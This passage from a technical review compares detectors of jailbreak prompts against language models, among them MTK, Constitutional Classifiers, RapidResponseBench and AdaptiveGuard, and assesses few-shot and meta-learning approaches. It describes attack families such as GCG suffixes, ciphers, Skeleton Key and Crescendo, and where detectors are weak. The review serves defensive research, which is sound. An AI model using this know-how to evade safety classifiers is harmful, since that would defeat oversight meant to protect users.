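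The last step uses an isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers. It repeatedly splits the data at random values and treats a point as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the rest. Zhang and colleagues train it only on harmless paths, so they can choose the false-positive rate in advance, at least for harmless prompts similar to those in the training data.

Another test compared MTK with seven other detectors on less typical harmless prompts. These were questions that contain alarming words but have an innocent purpose, such as a shopkeeper asking about common shoplifting methods. The jailbreaks in the comparison came from GCG, a program that searches for a string to append to a harmful request. The table shows six of the seven other detectors.

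| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Alarming but harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% |
| HSF | 38% | 5% | 32% |
| Gradient Cuff | 90% | 5% | 12% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 5% | 6% |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 6% | 4% |
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| SaP | 73% | 4% | 3% |

MTK, which protected the 2023 model Llama 2 7B in this test, did best overall. It flagged the alarming prompts less often than the ordinary ones, probably because prompts of this type make up a quarter of its stored harmless examples. Adding such prompts to the other detectors' training data reduced their false alarms, but most of them then caught fewer jailbreaks. SmoothLLM, which did almost as well as MTK, makes small random changes to the prompt and checks whether the model's response stays the same. That should work well against GCG, whose strings depend on exact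 characters, but less well against a story, which keeps its meaning when a few letters change.

The ten attacks in the wider evaluation were more varied, and MTK's average AUROC on Llama 2 was 0.94. MTK had the highest AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations of protected model and attack. All four protected models date from 2023 or 2024.

MTK also outperformed four other detectors when Zhang and colleagues attacked each detector directly. They gave GCG full access to the detector and used it to search for prompts that would obtain a harmful answer and avoid detection. The other four detectors caught between 0% and 28% of the attacks, while MTK caught 76% on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna 7B. MTK's score depends on positions in a sorted list, which change in jumps, so the search had to use a smooth approximation of the score. An attack with a better approximation might evade MTK more often.

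Sorting is less reliable when the new prompt is unlike any stored prompt. If a harmless request arrives in a cipher, all 1,600 stored prompts may be far from it, but MTK still sorts them, and the order may then depend on incidental features such as length. Adding harmless prompts in the same cipher to the store would help, but someone would have to recognise the cipher first.

### Learning what harmless prompts look like

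The remaining two detectors in this group also learn what harmless input looks like and flag whatever departs from it. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers models that take images as well as text. Its detector has a linear probe on every layer, trained on 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful inputs. Each probe uses its layer's activations to estimate the probability that an input is unsafe. The detector keeps the layers where the probe is more than 90% accurate and combines their estimates into a profile.

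The profile then goes into an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Liang and colleagues trained it on 320 harmless profiles, so it should reconstruct those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector's score is the squared reconstruction error.

On five attacks absent from training, the average AUROC was 0.9999 for each of three protected models, LLaVA-1.6 7B (2024), CogVLM (2023) and Qwen2.5-VL 7B (2025). Both stages were necessary. Without the probes, the autoencoder worked on raw activations and did worse than guessing, with an average AUROC below 0.5 on every model.

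The result also depended on which harmless inputs were in the test. When Liang and colleagues replaced them with inputs from another dataset, MM-Vet2, the average AUROC fell to between 0.968 and 0.982. These scores are still high, but the reconstruction errors suggest a serious problem with false alarms. For LLaVA, the threshold proposed for practical use is 0.075, while the average error on the harmless MM-Vet2 inputs was 0.107. The largest error on these inputs was 0.747, which means that at least about 5% of them exceeded the threshold. The true share is probably much larger. The averages for the other two models were also above their thresholds. JailDAM had the same problem with medical images, and it affects any detector that treats unfamiliar input as suspicious.

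In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) try to separate a prompt's goal from its framing, the way the request is presented. They used GPT-4.1 to write thousands of prompts that vary either the goal or the framing while keeping the other fixed. They then trained a small network on these prompts to split the protected model's activations into a part for the goal and a part for the framing. Their detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing part and flags prompts whose framing differs too much from that of about 1,200 harmless ones.

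The better version of FrameShield classified between 74% and 94% of the prompts correctly on eight protected models, from Llama 2 7B (2023) to Qwen3 4B (2025). An older detector, JBShield, scored between 59% and 75%. The test prompts came from the same collection that Farzam and colleagues created to train the network. That collection includes jailbreak framings, so the results are weak evidence about new disguises. FrameShield ignores the goal of a prompt, so it should help more with new harmful topics in a familiar framing. For the same reason, it may flag a harmless request phrased as a film script.

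### Noticing that the attacks have changed

An operator can also check whether recent attacks still resemble the known ones, which is easier than judging whether a given prompt is harmful. This check doesn't stop the first few attacks, but if they don't resemble the known ones, the operator learns that a new disguise is in use and that somebody should collect examples. AdaptiveGuard includes a novelty detector for the same purpose.

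Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, base their answer on conformal prediction, a method that turns any measure of strangeness into a probability statement. Their measure is the distance between a prompt's activations and the average for a known attack, adjusted for how much that attack varies in each direction. The method compares this distance with the distances of n other prompts from the same attack, which the operator has set aside for calibration. If m of them are at least as far from the average as the new prompt, then

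p = (1 + m)/(n + 1).

If 4 of 99 calibration prompts are at least as far away as the new prompt, p is 5/100, or 0.05. If the new prompt came from the known attack, it would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 prompts by distance, so p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. This holds for any distribution of distances, provided the new prompt and the calibration prompts are interchangeable.

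A single low value can still occur by chance, so the detector, Persist-3, combines evidence over time. It calculates −log p for each prompt and each known attack, then averages the last ten values for each attack. The lowest average belongs to the known attack that best fits the recent prompts. If even this average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row, Persist-3 raises an alarm.

Taking the lowest average prevents a common kind of false alarm. Suppose the known attacks are a Caesar cipher and a role-play template, and the operator is receiving Caesar prompts. These prompts look very strange compared with the role-play template, so a test that reacted to any strange comparison would report a new attack. Persist-3 raises no alarm because the prompts match the Caesar cipher.

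A simple calculation shows how fast the alarm can come. For prompts from a known attack, −log p averages about 1 when the method compares them with that attack. Suppose that an attacker switches to a new disguise, whose prompts score 3 against the old attack and higher against all others, and that the threshold is 2. After k new prompts, the average over the last ten is

(3k + 10 − k)/10 = 1 + 0.2k.

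It reaches 2 at the fifth new prompt, and the alarm goes off at the seventh. After twelve prompts, the old attack no longer influences the decision. A disguise that resembles a known one would score lower and might never reach the threshold.

Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the unseen attacks. A variant that accumulates evidence over the whole history detected 64.8%, but earlier attacks can keep affecting its decisions after a switch. Qian and colleagues also sent all prompts that followed an alarm in the stream to a stricter review. Adding this step to MTK or Meta's Prompt Guard 2 stopped a further 7 to 10 percentage points of the jailbreaks that would originally have succeeded.

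The main practical obstacle is that the method is designed for a stream of attacks. Harmless prompts don't resemble any known attack either, so ordinary traffic would constantly set off the alarm. An operator could apply the method only to prompts that another detector has already flagged, but a disguise that this detector misses completely would never enter the stream. Watching a single account avoids that problem if the account sends mostly attacks, but, like AdvGuard, it would miss a finished template that many people use once each.

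### Broad training and a check on the answer

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025) rely on broad training data. A language model writes large numbers of harmful and harmless conversations from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should and should not allow. It also rewrites them in many languages and styles, including those of known jailbreaks. One classifier trained on this data checks the prompt, and another checks the answer as the main model writes it.

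As with CourtGuard, the answer may be in plain language even if the prompt was not. An attacker can try to avoid this by asking for a disguised answer too, so the second classifier also needs broad training.

Red-teamers, people a company invites to attack its system, spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. In January 2026, Anthropic introduced a successor that judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. The company reports 1,700 hours of red-teaming for the new system and a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic.

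A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million prompts. If 100 of the million were attacks and the system refused them all, the other 400 refusals would be mistakes. At the 5% false-positive rate used to test MTK, a million prompts would produce about 50,000 false alarms. Of the methods here, only Anthropic's has a published refusal rate low enough for a general assistant.

Its performance on new disguises is harder to compare with the others. Red-teamers can invent disguises that aren't in the training data, which makes their attacks more realistic than a fixed set of prompts. But we can't tell from the hours they spent what share of new disguises the classifiers would catch. Measuring that share would take a leave-one-family-out test that includes harmless requests in the same disguise.

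## How quickly do ordinary detectors learn a new disguise from a few examples?

An operator can fine-tune an existing detector on a few prompts in a new disguise. This takes no meta-training, and published tests suggest that it works quickly. A meta-trained detector has to beat this baseline by needing fewer examples or less time, or by raising fewer false alarms.

### One example and a thousand variants

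*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a defended model resists a type of jailbreak after the defender has seen only a few examples of it. Its benchmark, RapidResponseBench, covers six attack strategies. For each strategy, the defence learns from successful attacks that use one version of the strategy, then is tested on new attacks that use both that version and an altered one.

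| Strategy | Version the defence learns from | Altered version, for testing only |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewords the request until it succeeds | Adds misspelled or translated words |
| ReNeLLM | The request sits in a table or program to complete | The request sits in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also dictates how the answer begins |
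| Many-shot | Shows many examples of a model giving harmful answers | Shows more of them |
| Crescendo | A conversation drifts towards the request | The user's messages are also encoded |
| Cipher | Caesar cipher or numerical character codes | Morse code |

The altered versions test whether a defence can cope with changes to a known attack. They are not new disguise families, because the defence has already learned from the strategy behind each one. Morse code is the closest to a new family, but by then the defence has learned from two other encodings.

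The benchmark puts Llama Guard 2 in front of three main models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B). An attack succeeds only if it gets past the guard and gets a harmful answer from the main model.

Since a handful of jailbreaks is very little training data, Peng and colleagues generate more. Llama 3.1 70B reads an observed jailbreak, summarises its strategy and writes a new prompt that applies the strategy to a different harmful request. They make 1,000 such attempts per strategy and compare five ways of using the results:

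- fine-tuning Llama Guard 2 with LoRA;
- writing search patterns, known as regular expressions, that match the jailbreaks;
- training a small classifier on prompt embeddings;
- showing the guard the five most similar jailbreaks along with each new prompt;
- adding a protective instruction to the end of the user's prompt.

Fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each strategy, it reduced the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same versions and more than 15-fold on the altered ones. Search patterns reduced it more than 15-fold on the same versions but lost much more of their effect on the altered ones, as one would expect from a method that matches particular wording.

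The generated variants account for much of the improvement. The average attack success rate over both versions was 12% when the guard trained only on copies of the one observed example per strategy, and about 1.3% with 1,000 generation attempts per strategy. Peng and colleagues repeated the examples until both training sets were the same size, so the difference comes from the variety of the prompts, not longer training. The choice of generator mattered less. Switching from the weakest generator (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) cut the attack success rate by about 40%, and the models in between did not improve steadily with size.

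The generator and meta-training are both meant to supply prior knowledge of how a disguise varies from one request to another, so it is harder for a meta-trained detector to outperform one trained on the generator's output. The training set for "one example" holds 10,000 to 12,000 prompts, half of them harmless, and one pass through it in batches of 32 takes about 310 to 375 gradient steps. In the one-parameter example, the advantage of a meta-trained start had almost disappeared after ten steps. A real guard has millions of adjustable weights and may behave differently, but an experiment that compares detectors after five steps on ten prompts would leave out the strongest ordinary method. An operator could also fine-tune a meta-trained detector on generated variants.

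### What the guard learns from the variants

All the harmless prompts in the benchmark come from WildChat, a collection of real questions to ChatGPT, filtered to remove inappropriate content. Peng and colleagues adjusted the fine-tuned guard's threshold on the training data so that the system would refuse as many harmless prompts as before, and its refusal rate on WildChat rose only slightly. But the set contains no harmless prompts written to match the six strategies, so the test can't show whether the guard recognises harmful requests in Morse code or simply flags all Morse code.

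Some generated prompts can train the guard to flag the disguise itself. Peng and colleagues give examples in which the generator kept the disguise but lost the harmful request. One prompt in character codes decodes to a muddled question about secure access to a network. Another, in the style of Skeleton Key, is a question about how to make a device that warns a community of an emergency. If such prompts enter the training data as jailbreaks, the guard learns to flag harmless requests in this form. Its measured attack success rate might even fall as a result.

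A short program avoids these errors when the disguise is a fixed encoding. A language model is more useful for stories and role-play, which no simple rule can produce.

*Rapid Poison* (2026) studied attackers who plant misleading examples in the updates. It rebuilt the method with the newer Llama Guard 4, used Gemini as the generator, and again took its harmless training prompts from WildChat.

### Two updates with AdaptiveGuard

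AdaptiveGuard, by Yang and colleagues, learns from observed jailbreaks one at a time, without generated variants. The guard is a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. A novelty detector selects which prompts the guard should learn from.

The novelty detector averages the activations in GPT-2's second-to-last layer over the whole prompt x, which gives a point f(x). It then measures the Mahalanobis distance from this point to the average safe training prompt and to the average unsafe one:

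d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)].

Here c is either "safe" or "unsafe", μ_c is the average point for that class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much training prompts vary in each direction around their class average. The inverse of Σ gives less weight to differences in directions where prompts vary a lot. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 in feature s and 10 in an unrelated feature t. A prompt 5 units from the average in s has a distance of 5, while one 5 units away in t has a distance of 0.5. AdaptiveGuard takes the smaller of the distances to the two classes and treats the prompt as new if that distance is larger than the distances of 99% of the training prompts.

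To test the updates, Yang and colleagues disguised harmful requests with ten techniques, including Base64, a Caesar cipher, Zulu, code and several role-play templates. For each technique, they kept 50 prompts for testing and gave the guard the remaining 50 or so one at a time, making a small LoRA update after each. AdaptiveGuard reached its best recall after a median of 2 updates, and Llama Guard 3 after a median of 4. On the technique each took longest to learn, AdaptiveGuard needed 38 updates and Llama Guard 3 needed 44. An update took 0.6 seconds for AdaptiveGuard and 2.0 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, so computing time was not much of a constraint for either.

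Templates were the easiest to learn. AdaptiveGuard needed only 2 updates for AIM, a well-known persona, and for SmartGPT, the template from Yang and colleagues' first test of Llama Guard. Both guards learned Base64 and Zulu more slowly, and their recall on these often levelled off lower than on simpler attacks. GPT-2 is very unlikely to understand a request in Base64, so it must have learned to recognise what encoded text looks like.

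These results are weak evidence that a guard can learn to judge requests in a new disguise after two examples. Every prompt in the updates and every disguised prompt in the test was harmful, so a guard that flagged anything unusual would have scored 100%. Yang and colleagues also took all of these prompts from the 992 jailbreaks, out of 1,050, that the novelty detector had already marked as new. An operator could therefore have caught every test prompt without any updates by blocking everything the detector marked.

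The jailbreaks were also easy to recognise as new. The prompts used to train GPT-2 to recognise safe and unsafe requests were all shorter than 100 characters, so a long role-play template stood out by its length. Training also included 17,176 jailbreaks from a public collection, JailbreakV-28k, to help the novelty detector separate jailbreaks from plain prompts, so some of the ten techniques may already have been in the training data.

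False alarms would be a problem in real traffic. The novelty detector's recall of 95.5% and precision of 96.8% imply that it wrongly marked about 33 of 954 plain prompts (3.5%) as new. At that rate, a million plain prompts would produce about 35,000 false candidates for updates. The experiment didn't test how learning from such prompts affects a guard, since the updates used only real jailbreaks.

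### Harmless prompts in the new disguise

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG, a more recent system that includes the missing harmless prompts. The Chinese security company Sangfor has used it since April 2026 to update its guard, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. When the company's security team confirms a new disguise, it writes a description and supplies at least 30 examples. A language model works out the rewriting rules behind the examples and applies them to stored, labelled requests. This produces about 4,000 prompts in the new disguise, half of them harmless. Between 20% and 30% of the harmless prompts are designed to be hard to tell from harmful requests.

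For role-play, the guard most needed harmless examples. The original guard already caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts, but it also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. After an update, it caught 97.7% of the harmful prompts and flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. A test with only harmful prompts would have shown almost no improvement.

The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for the three disguises in the study. The last column is for AdaptiveGuard's lighter method, a LoRA update. Ming and colleagues gave this method all the generated prompts, including those that AdaptiveGuard's novelty detector had not marked.

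| Disguise | Original guard | Just before its own update | After its own update | AdaptiveGuard's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 93.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 94.5 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 92.5 |

Before training on requests disguised in mathematical symbols, the guard had trained on two other disguises and three new harmful topics. That earlier training raised its F1 on the symbol disguise by about 11 points, and training on the symbol disguise itself added another 28. Under ordinary training, a detector trained on a few other disguises evidently still needs examples of a new one. The study doesn't show whether the earlier training reduced the number of examples needed, which is the goal of meta-training.

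The LoRA update came within five points of full retraining on all three disguises, so the generated prompts probably mattered more than the training method. The novelty detector did much worse than in Yang and colleagues' experiment. It marked only 20% to 60% of the generated prompts in four of the six threats, and none in the other two, because their harmful content was false information in ordinary language.

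SESG also generalized beyond the wording in Sangfor's own traffic. For each disguise, Ming and colleagues built a second test set from a published attack that uses the same technique. The final guard's F1 on these sets was between 92.4% and 97.1%. Like the altered versions in RapidResponseBench, these sets test variation within a family.

Updating the guard takes about 16 hours, or 24 if it needs a further round of training. People spend about 2 of the 16 hours confirming the threat and preparing the examples. Generating prompts takes 5 hours, checking and selecting them takes 3, and training takes 6. A detector that could adapt from the first 30 examples in a few minutes, with the same accuracy, would save nearly 14 hours. That would help while an attack is spreading, but people would not notice the attack any sooner.

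Sangfor's guard faced 15 new threats in two months, and SESG dealt with 14 of them. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a rare language, because the models that generate the training prompts are weak in such languages. Meta-training might help more here because the detector would learn from a few real examples instead of generated prompts, though it would still have to understand the language.

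All these results come from the company that sells the guard, and Ming and colleagues chose six of the 15 threats for the study. Each update also began with at least 30 examples, so the results don't show whether five would have been enough.

### Updating a detector on its own verdicts

The methods so far need someone to confirm which prompts are harmful. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tried to keep a detector up to date with almost no human labels. Their dataset covers February to December 2023 and has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. The detector is a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

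A detector was first trained on one month of labelled prompts and left unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The next experiment used self-training. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and a new detector trained on all the prompts so far as if those labels were correct.

| Training | Jailbreaks missed at 1% false positives | Jailbreaks missed at 0.1% false positives |
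|---|---|---|
| First month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Self-training did as well as having a person label every prompt. It worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so the detector could label most new ones correctly before training on them. Repeated templates in the dataset probably helped too. Piet and colleagues simulated 3,000 of the jailbreaks by choosing from 76 templates according to their popularity on a jailbreak website and adding different harmful requests, so each template appears about 40 times on average. The results don't show how many copies of a new template the detector needs before it catches the rest.

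The method can also reinforce mistakes. If the detector labels a new jailbreak harmless, the next round of training teaches it to keep doing so. This seems to have happened when Piet and colleagues started with only one week of labelled data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of the jailbreaks, slightly more than the 2.0% missed by a detector they never retrained. A detector retrained with human labels missed 0.2%. Training on only the half of the data about which the detector was least certain raised the miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2% at the same false-positive rate.

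The self-trained detector missed most attacks that were very different from those in the dataset. Piet and colleagues tested it on prompts from the search programs GCG and AutoDAN, neither of which appears there. Of the prompts that obtained a harmful answer, it caught 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN. No amount of training on its own verdicts is likely to correct this, because it would mislabel most of these attacks.

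For such attacks, they propose a second method, called active monitoring, which tests what a suspicious prompt does.

1. Check the main model's answer with a moderation tool, and continue only if the tool flags it as harmful.
2. Have a language model separate the prompt's wrapper from the harmful request inside it.
3. Put ten other harmful requests into the wrapper, each asking for a different kind of harm, and send the results to a test model.
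4. Report a jailbreak if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm.

A reusable jailbreak should produce many kinds of harm, while a prompt that works for only one request should produce only one kind. The wording of the wrapper doesn't matter, so active monitoring needs no examples of it. It caught 79% of successful GCG prompts and 51% of successful AutoDAN prompts. On the main dataset, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that obtained a harmful answer, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The miss rate was 18.5% when failed jailbreaks were included, because the method ignores them.

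This is too slow to protect the first user conversation in which an attack appears, because the main model has already answered. It could still collect the harmful examples for a few-shot detector's support set, but the harmless ones would have to come from somewhere else.

*Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the model's answers, but it updates the protected model itself. When a small classifier flags an answer as harmful, the system pairs the prompt with a refusal and fine-tunes the model on that pair with LoRA. The fine-tuning data also includes ordinary questions and answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.

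Yu and colleagues also tested Figstep, an attack that puts a harmful request into an image. Before any updates, LLaVA 1.6 7B refused none of these prompts. With the updates, it failed to refuse only 1.4% of them over the whole test and refused all of them in the second half, while still answering all the ordinary questions. Yu and colleagues estimate that it needed fewer than ten attacks to learn this. But Figstep combines every image with the same text, which gives the model an easy pattern to refuse. The test had no harmless images with that text, so it didn't check whether the model would refuse those too.

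Their system can work even when its classifier misses most attacks. Against a very long text attack on Llama 3 8B, the classifier initially recognised only 18.2% of the harmful answers, yet the updated model refused all but 1.0% of the attacks over the whole test. If the same attack arrives many times, catching a few can supply enough examples to stop the rest. This would not protect against an attacker who needs only one answer.

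### Forgetting old disguises

Training on new data can damage what a detector has already learned, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In the one-parameter example, joint training on families A and B gives a weight of 3, where the loss on A is 4.5. Fine-tuning on B alone moves the weight towards 4, where the loss on A is 8, because there are no examples of A to pull it back.

LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, but the detector's verdicts also depend on the correction LoRA adds, so the detector can still forget what it learned earlier. Yang and colleagues tested detectors updated with LoRA and with full fine-tuning on 954 plain prompts, 640 of them unsafe. The median F1 was 85.2% with LoRA and 80.0% with full fine-tuning, and they conclude that LoRA preserves earlier knowledge better.

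The result for full fine-tuning may be worse than it looks. If F1 treats "unsafe" as the positive class, a guard that called every prompt unsafe would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 640/954, or 67.1%, which gives an F1 of 80.3%. The fully fine-tuned guard had a recall of 100% on each disguise, and its F1 was between 80.0% and 80.1% for all ten techniques, so it had probably stopped telling safe prompts from unsafe ones almost completely.

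The F1 for LoRA is harder to interpret, because a guard could reach 85.2% either by catching 74% of the unsafe prompts and flagging no safe ones, or by catching every unsafe prompt and flagging 71% of the safe ones. The score changed by at most 0.4 points during the updates, which suggests that they did little damage on plain prompts. But we can't tell from the F1 how many false alarms the guard raised before the updates.

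Training on old and new prompts together is a more direct remedy. For each update, SESG starts again from the original base model, rather than the latest guard, and trains it on the prompts retained from every round. The guard's F1 on classical Chinese was 96.7% after the update for that disguise and 96.2% five updates later. Its scores on six general safety benchmarks changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points over all six updates.

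This approach becomes more expensive as the training set grows. Piet and colleagues also retrain on all earlier data, and they warn that their method could become too expensive over several years. SESG limits the growth by keeping every generated prompt that the current guard misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, but only a sample of the easy ones. This left 50% to 70% of each set of 4,000 prompts. Keeping only the difficult prompts lowered F1 by eight or nine points in the two rounds that Ming and colleagues examined. The easy prompts apparently stop the guard from overcorrecting, and a meta-trained detector would need similar protection.

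Updates can also damage the classifier that selects the next training examples. In an alternative version of Yu and colleagues' system, the classifier read activations that the updates had changed. It mistook more ordinary prompts for attacks, and the model then learned to refuse them. In one test, the updated model refused 10.7% of ordinary questions, compared with 2.3% for the standard version. In the standard version, the classifier reads a middle layer and LoRA is applied only to later layers, so the updates don't change the classifier's input.

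An operator could instead keep a separate LoRA correction for each disguise, so that no update overwrites another. But then the operator has to decide which correction to use for each prompt. Running all of them would take more computation and flag more harmless prompts. If 20 corrected detectors each flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, and their errors are independent, together they flag about 2%.

Storing examples outside the model avoids overwriting its weights. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) adds jailbreaks from new public datasets to its store at a fixed interval, such as weekly or monthly, along with summaries of attack methods from research papers. The detector keeps its old examples as it gains new ones, but these updates can include a disguise only after somebody has published it.

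## What has meta-training added where it has been tried?

Searches of research preprints found no prompt detector meta-trained over disguise families. The searches did not cover the wider web, and a company could be using such a detector without publishing it. The evidence on meta-training therefore comes from related problems, mainly detecting manipulated images, network intrusions, synthetic speech and hate speech.

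Some names in the literature wrongly suggest meta-learning. Meta-SecAlign is a language model from the company Meta that resists prompt injection. In *MetaDefense*, Jiang and Pan (2025) fine-tune a language model in the ordinary way to judge whether a prompt, or the model's own unfinished answer, is harmful. Yang and colleagues also trained AdaptiveGuard in the ordinary way, although it does adapt to new jailbreaks.

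*META-IR* (Miraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to meta-training a detector because it treats each jailbreak family as a task, but it trains the protected model instead. The model writes a step-by-step analysis of a prompt's risks before it answers. An inner loop searches through alternative versions of this analysis and scores them for safety, helpfulness and quality of reasoning. An outer loop then adjusts the model's weights to raise the average score over all families.

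Unlike in MAML, the inner loop has no support set, so the model is never trained to learn a family from a few labelled examples. An objective that averages a score over families without adapting the model to each one is closer to joint training than to MAML.

On Llama 3.1 8B, META-IR reduced the attack success rate from 48.2% to 8.9%, while STAIR, an earlier method with a fixed form of reasoning, reached 28.1%. The whole difference can't be attributed to meta-learning, because META-IR also trained on data it had generated itself and on up to 3,000 additional jailbreaks. Miraj and colleagues report that removing the meta-learning part weakened the model's risk analysis. META-IR scored slightly lower than STAIR for helpfulness on harmless prompts (0.879 against 0.907). Some of the training and test prompts came from the same source, WildJailbreak, so the results are weak evidence of how well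 META-IR handles new disguises.

### Manipulated images

The closest precedent for a meta-trained detector of disguised harmful prompts is MetaAdvDet, from 2019. It detects adversarial images, which an attacker has altered, often invisibly, to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. Ma and colleagues developed it because ordinary detectors needed tens of thousands of examples of an attack, and new attacks appeared faster than anyone could collect those examples. Operators face much the same problem with jailbreaks.

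The detector was trained on nine attacks and tested on five others. Each task contained real images and images altered by one attack. The 20,000 tasks were much less varied than they could have been, because each combined one attack with one of ten image categories, such as cats or trucks, giving at most 90 combinations.

The training followed MAML, with 12 inner steps per task. At test time, the detector received one or five examples each of real and manipulated images, took 20 fine-tuning steps and then classified 30 other images. The main baseline was a network of the same design trained on the pooled data, with equal numbers of real and manipulated images. It took the same fine-tuning steps on the same few examples.

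The table gives F1 scores on three sets of images: small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). NeuralFP and TransformDet are two rival detectors.

| Images | Examples per class | Ordinary network | NeuralFP | TransformDet | MetaAdvDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.536 | 0.698 | 0.662 | 0.685 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.643 | 0.700 | 0.697 | 0.791 |
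| MNIST | 1 | 0.797 | 0.780 | 0.840 | 0.987 |
| MNIST | 5 | 0.808 | 0.906 | 0.904 | 0.993 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.712 | 0.848 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 0.850 | 0.817 | 0.879 | 0.944 |

MetaAdvDet beat the ordinary network in every row, often by a wide margin. But its one-example result on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that it can detect new attacks, because F1 here treats real images as the positive class. If half the test images are real, a detector that calls every image real has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.667. Random guessing scores about 0.5. With one example, MetaAdvDet and NeuralFP scored barely higher than a detector that calls every image real, and the ordinary network did little better than guessing. The five-example score of 0.791 is much better evidence that MetaAdvDet had learned to detect the new attacks.

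On CIFAR-10, MetaAdvDet did better after one fine-tuning step than the ordinary network did after any number of steps tested. In the one-parameter example, by contrast, ten steps removed nearly all of the advantage of a meta-trained start, but that example assumed that the support set represents the family perfectly. With only a few images, extra steps may mostly fit the peculiarities of those images.

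The gains were largest for attacks that looked least like the training attacks. With five examples, MetaAdvDet's F1 was 0.920 on an attack that bends the picture slightly and 0.855 on one that inverts its colours, against 0.589 and 0.657 for the ordinary network. The scores were closer, at 0.735 and 0.670, on NewtonFool, which adds fine noise as many of the training attacks do. This pattern is encouraging because a new disguise for a harmful prompt may also look quite unlike the old ones.

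However, detecting manipulated images is easier than detecting disguised prompts in one important way, because every manipulated image in these tests is an attack and the detector only has to recognize the manipulation. A prompt detector that learns to recognize a cipher will also flag harmless prompts written in it. MetaAdvDet shows that meta-training can help a detector learn a new surface pattern from a few examples, but published tests suggest that ordinary guards already learn the surface patterns of disguised prompts quickly.

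### General skill or faster learning?

A meta-trained detector can do well on a new attack either because it learns quickly from the examples or because it was already good at detecting attacks in general. An experiment by Ma and colleagues helps distinguish these explanations. In the standard version, label 1 always meant "real" and label 0 always meant "manipulated". In the other version, they shuffled the two labels in each task, so the network could learn what each label meant only from the support set.

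| Examples per class | Fixed labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.686 | 0.616 |
| 5 | 0.787 | 0.772 |

Fixed labels let the network apply general knowledge of manipulated images to a new task, which raised its score by 7 points with one example but only 1.5 points with five. Much of the five-example score therefore seems to come from the examples. The comparison is imperfect because shuffling the labels also makes training harder. Ma and colleagues don't report a score with no examples, which would have measured general skill more directly.

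General skill would probably matter more for a prompt detector. A language model that can read a disguised request already has most of what it needs to judge whether the request is harmful, and "harmful" means the same thing in every family. Shuffling the labels during meta-training would force the detector to use its examples, but it would also stop it from using what it knows about harm.

Another experiment suggests that meta-training adds little when the ordinary detector is already good. Ma and colleagues trained both detectors on one set of images, using all the attacks, and tested them on another set. When they trained on digits and tested on clothes, the ordinary network had a one-example F1 of 0.698 and MetaAdvDet had 0.799. When they trained on clothes and tested on digits, the ordinary network scored 0.950 and MetaAdvDet 0.956.

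All of these networks were small. MetaAdvDet had three convolutional layers and started from random weights. Nobody compared it with a simple classifier fitted to the outputs of a large pretrained network, which is the obvious alternative today. One of the five test attacks, EAD, extends the C&W attack from the training set, so it was not completely new.

Ma and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the detector's weights. Given five examples of the resulting images, the detector had an F1 on CIFAR-10 of 0.633 for one attack and 0.607 for another, and the ordinary network did worse. A detector could get 0.667 by calling every image real.

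### Network intrusions

Intrusion detectors monitor network traffic for signs of an attack, and attackers keep inventing new ones. Roy, Mili and Boker (2026), in *A Multi-directional Meta-Learning Framework for Class-Generalizable Anomaly Detection*, trained a detector to catch kinds of attack it had no examples of. In each round of training, the detector first learns what normal traffic looks like, then adjusts its classifier on 5 to 50 examples of each of several known attacks. The combination of normal traffic and attacks changes from round to round so that the detector doesn't become tied to one combination.

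The table shows the AUROC on the five attacks that Roy and colleagues held out of training entirely, together with the best result from five other methods.

| Held-out attack | Best other method | Meta-trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Flood of requests (DDoS-HOIC) | 0.890 | 0.926 |
| Infiltration of a network | 0.757 | 0.830 |
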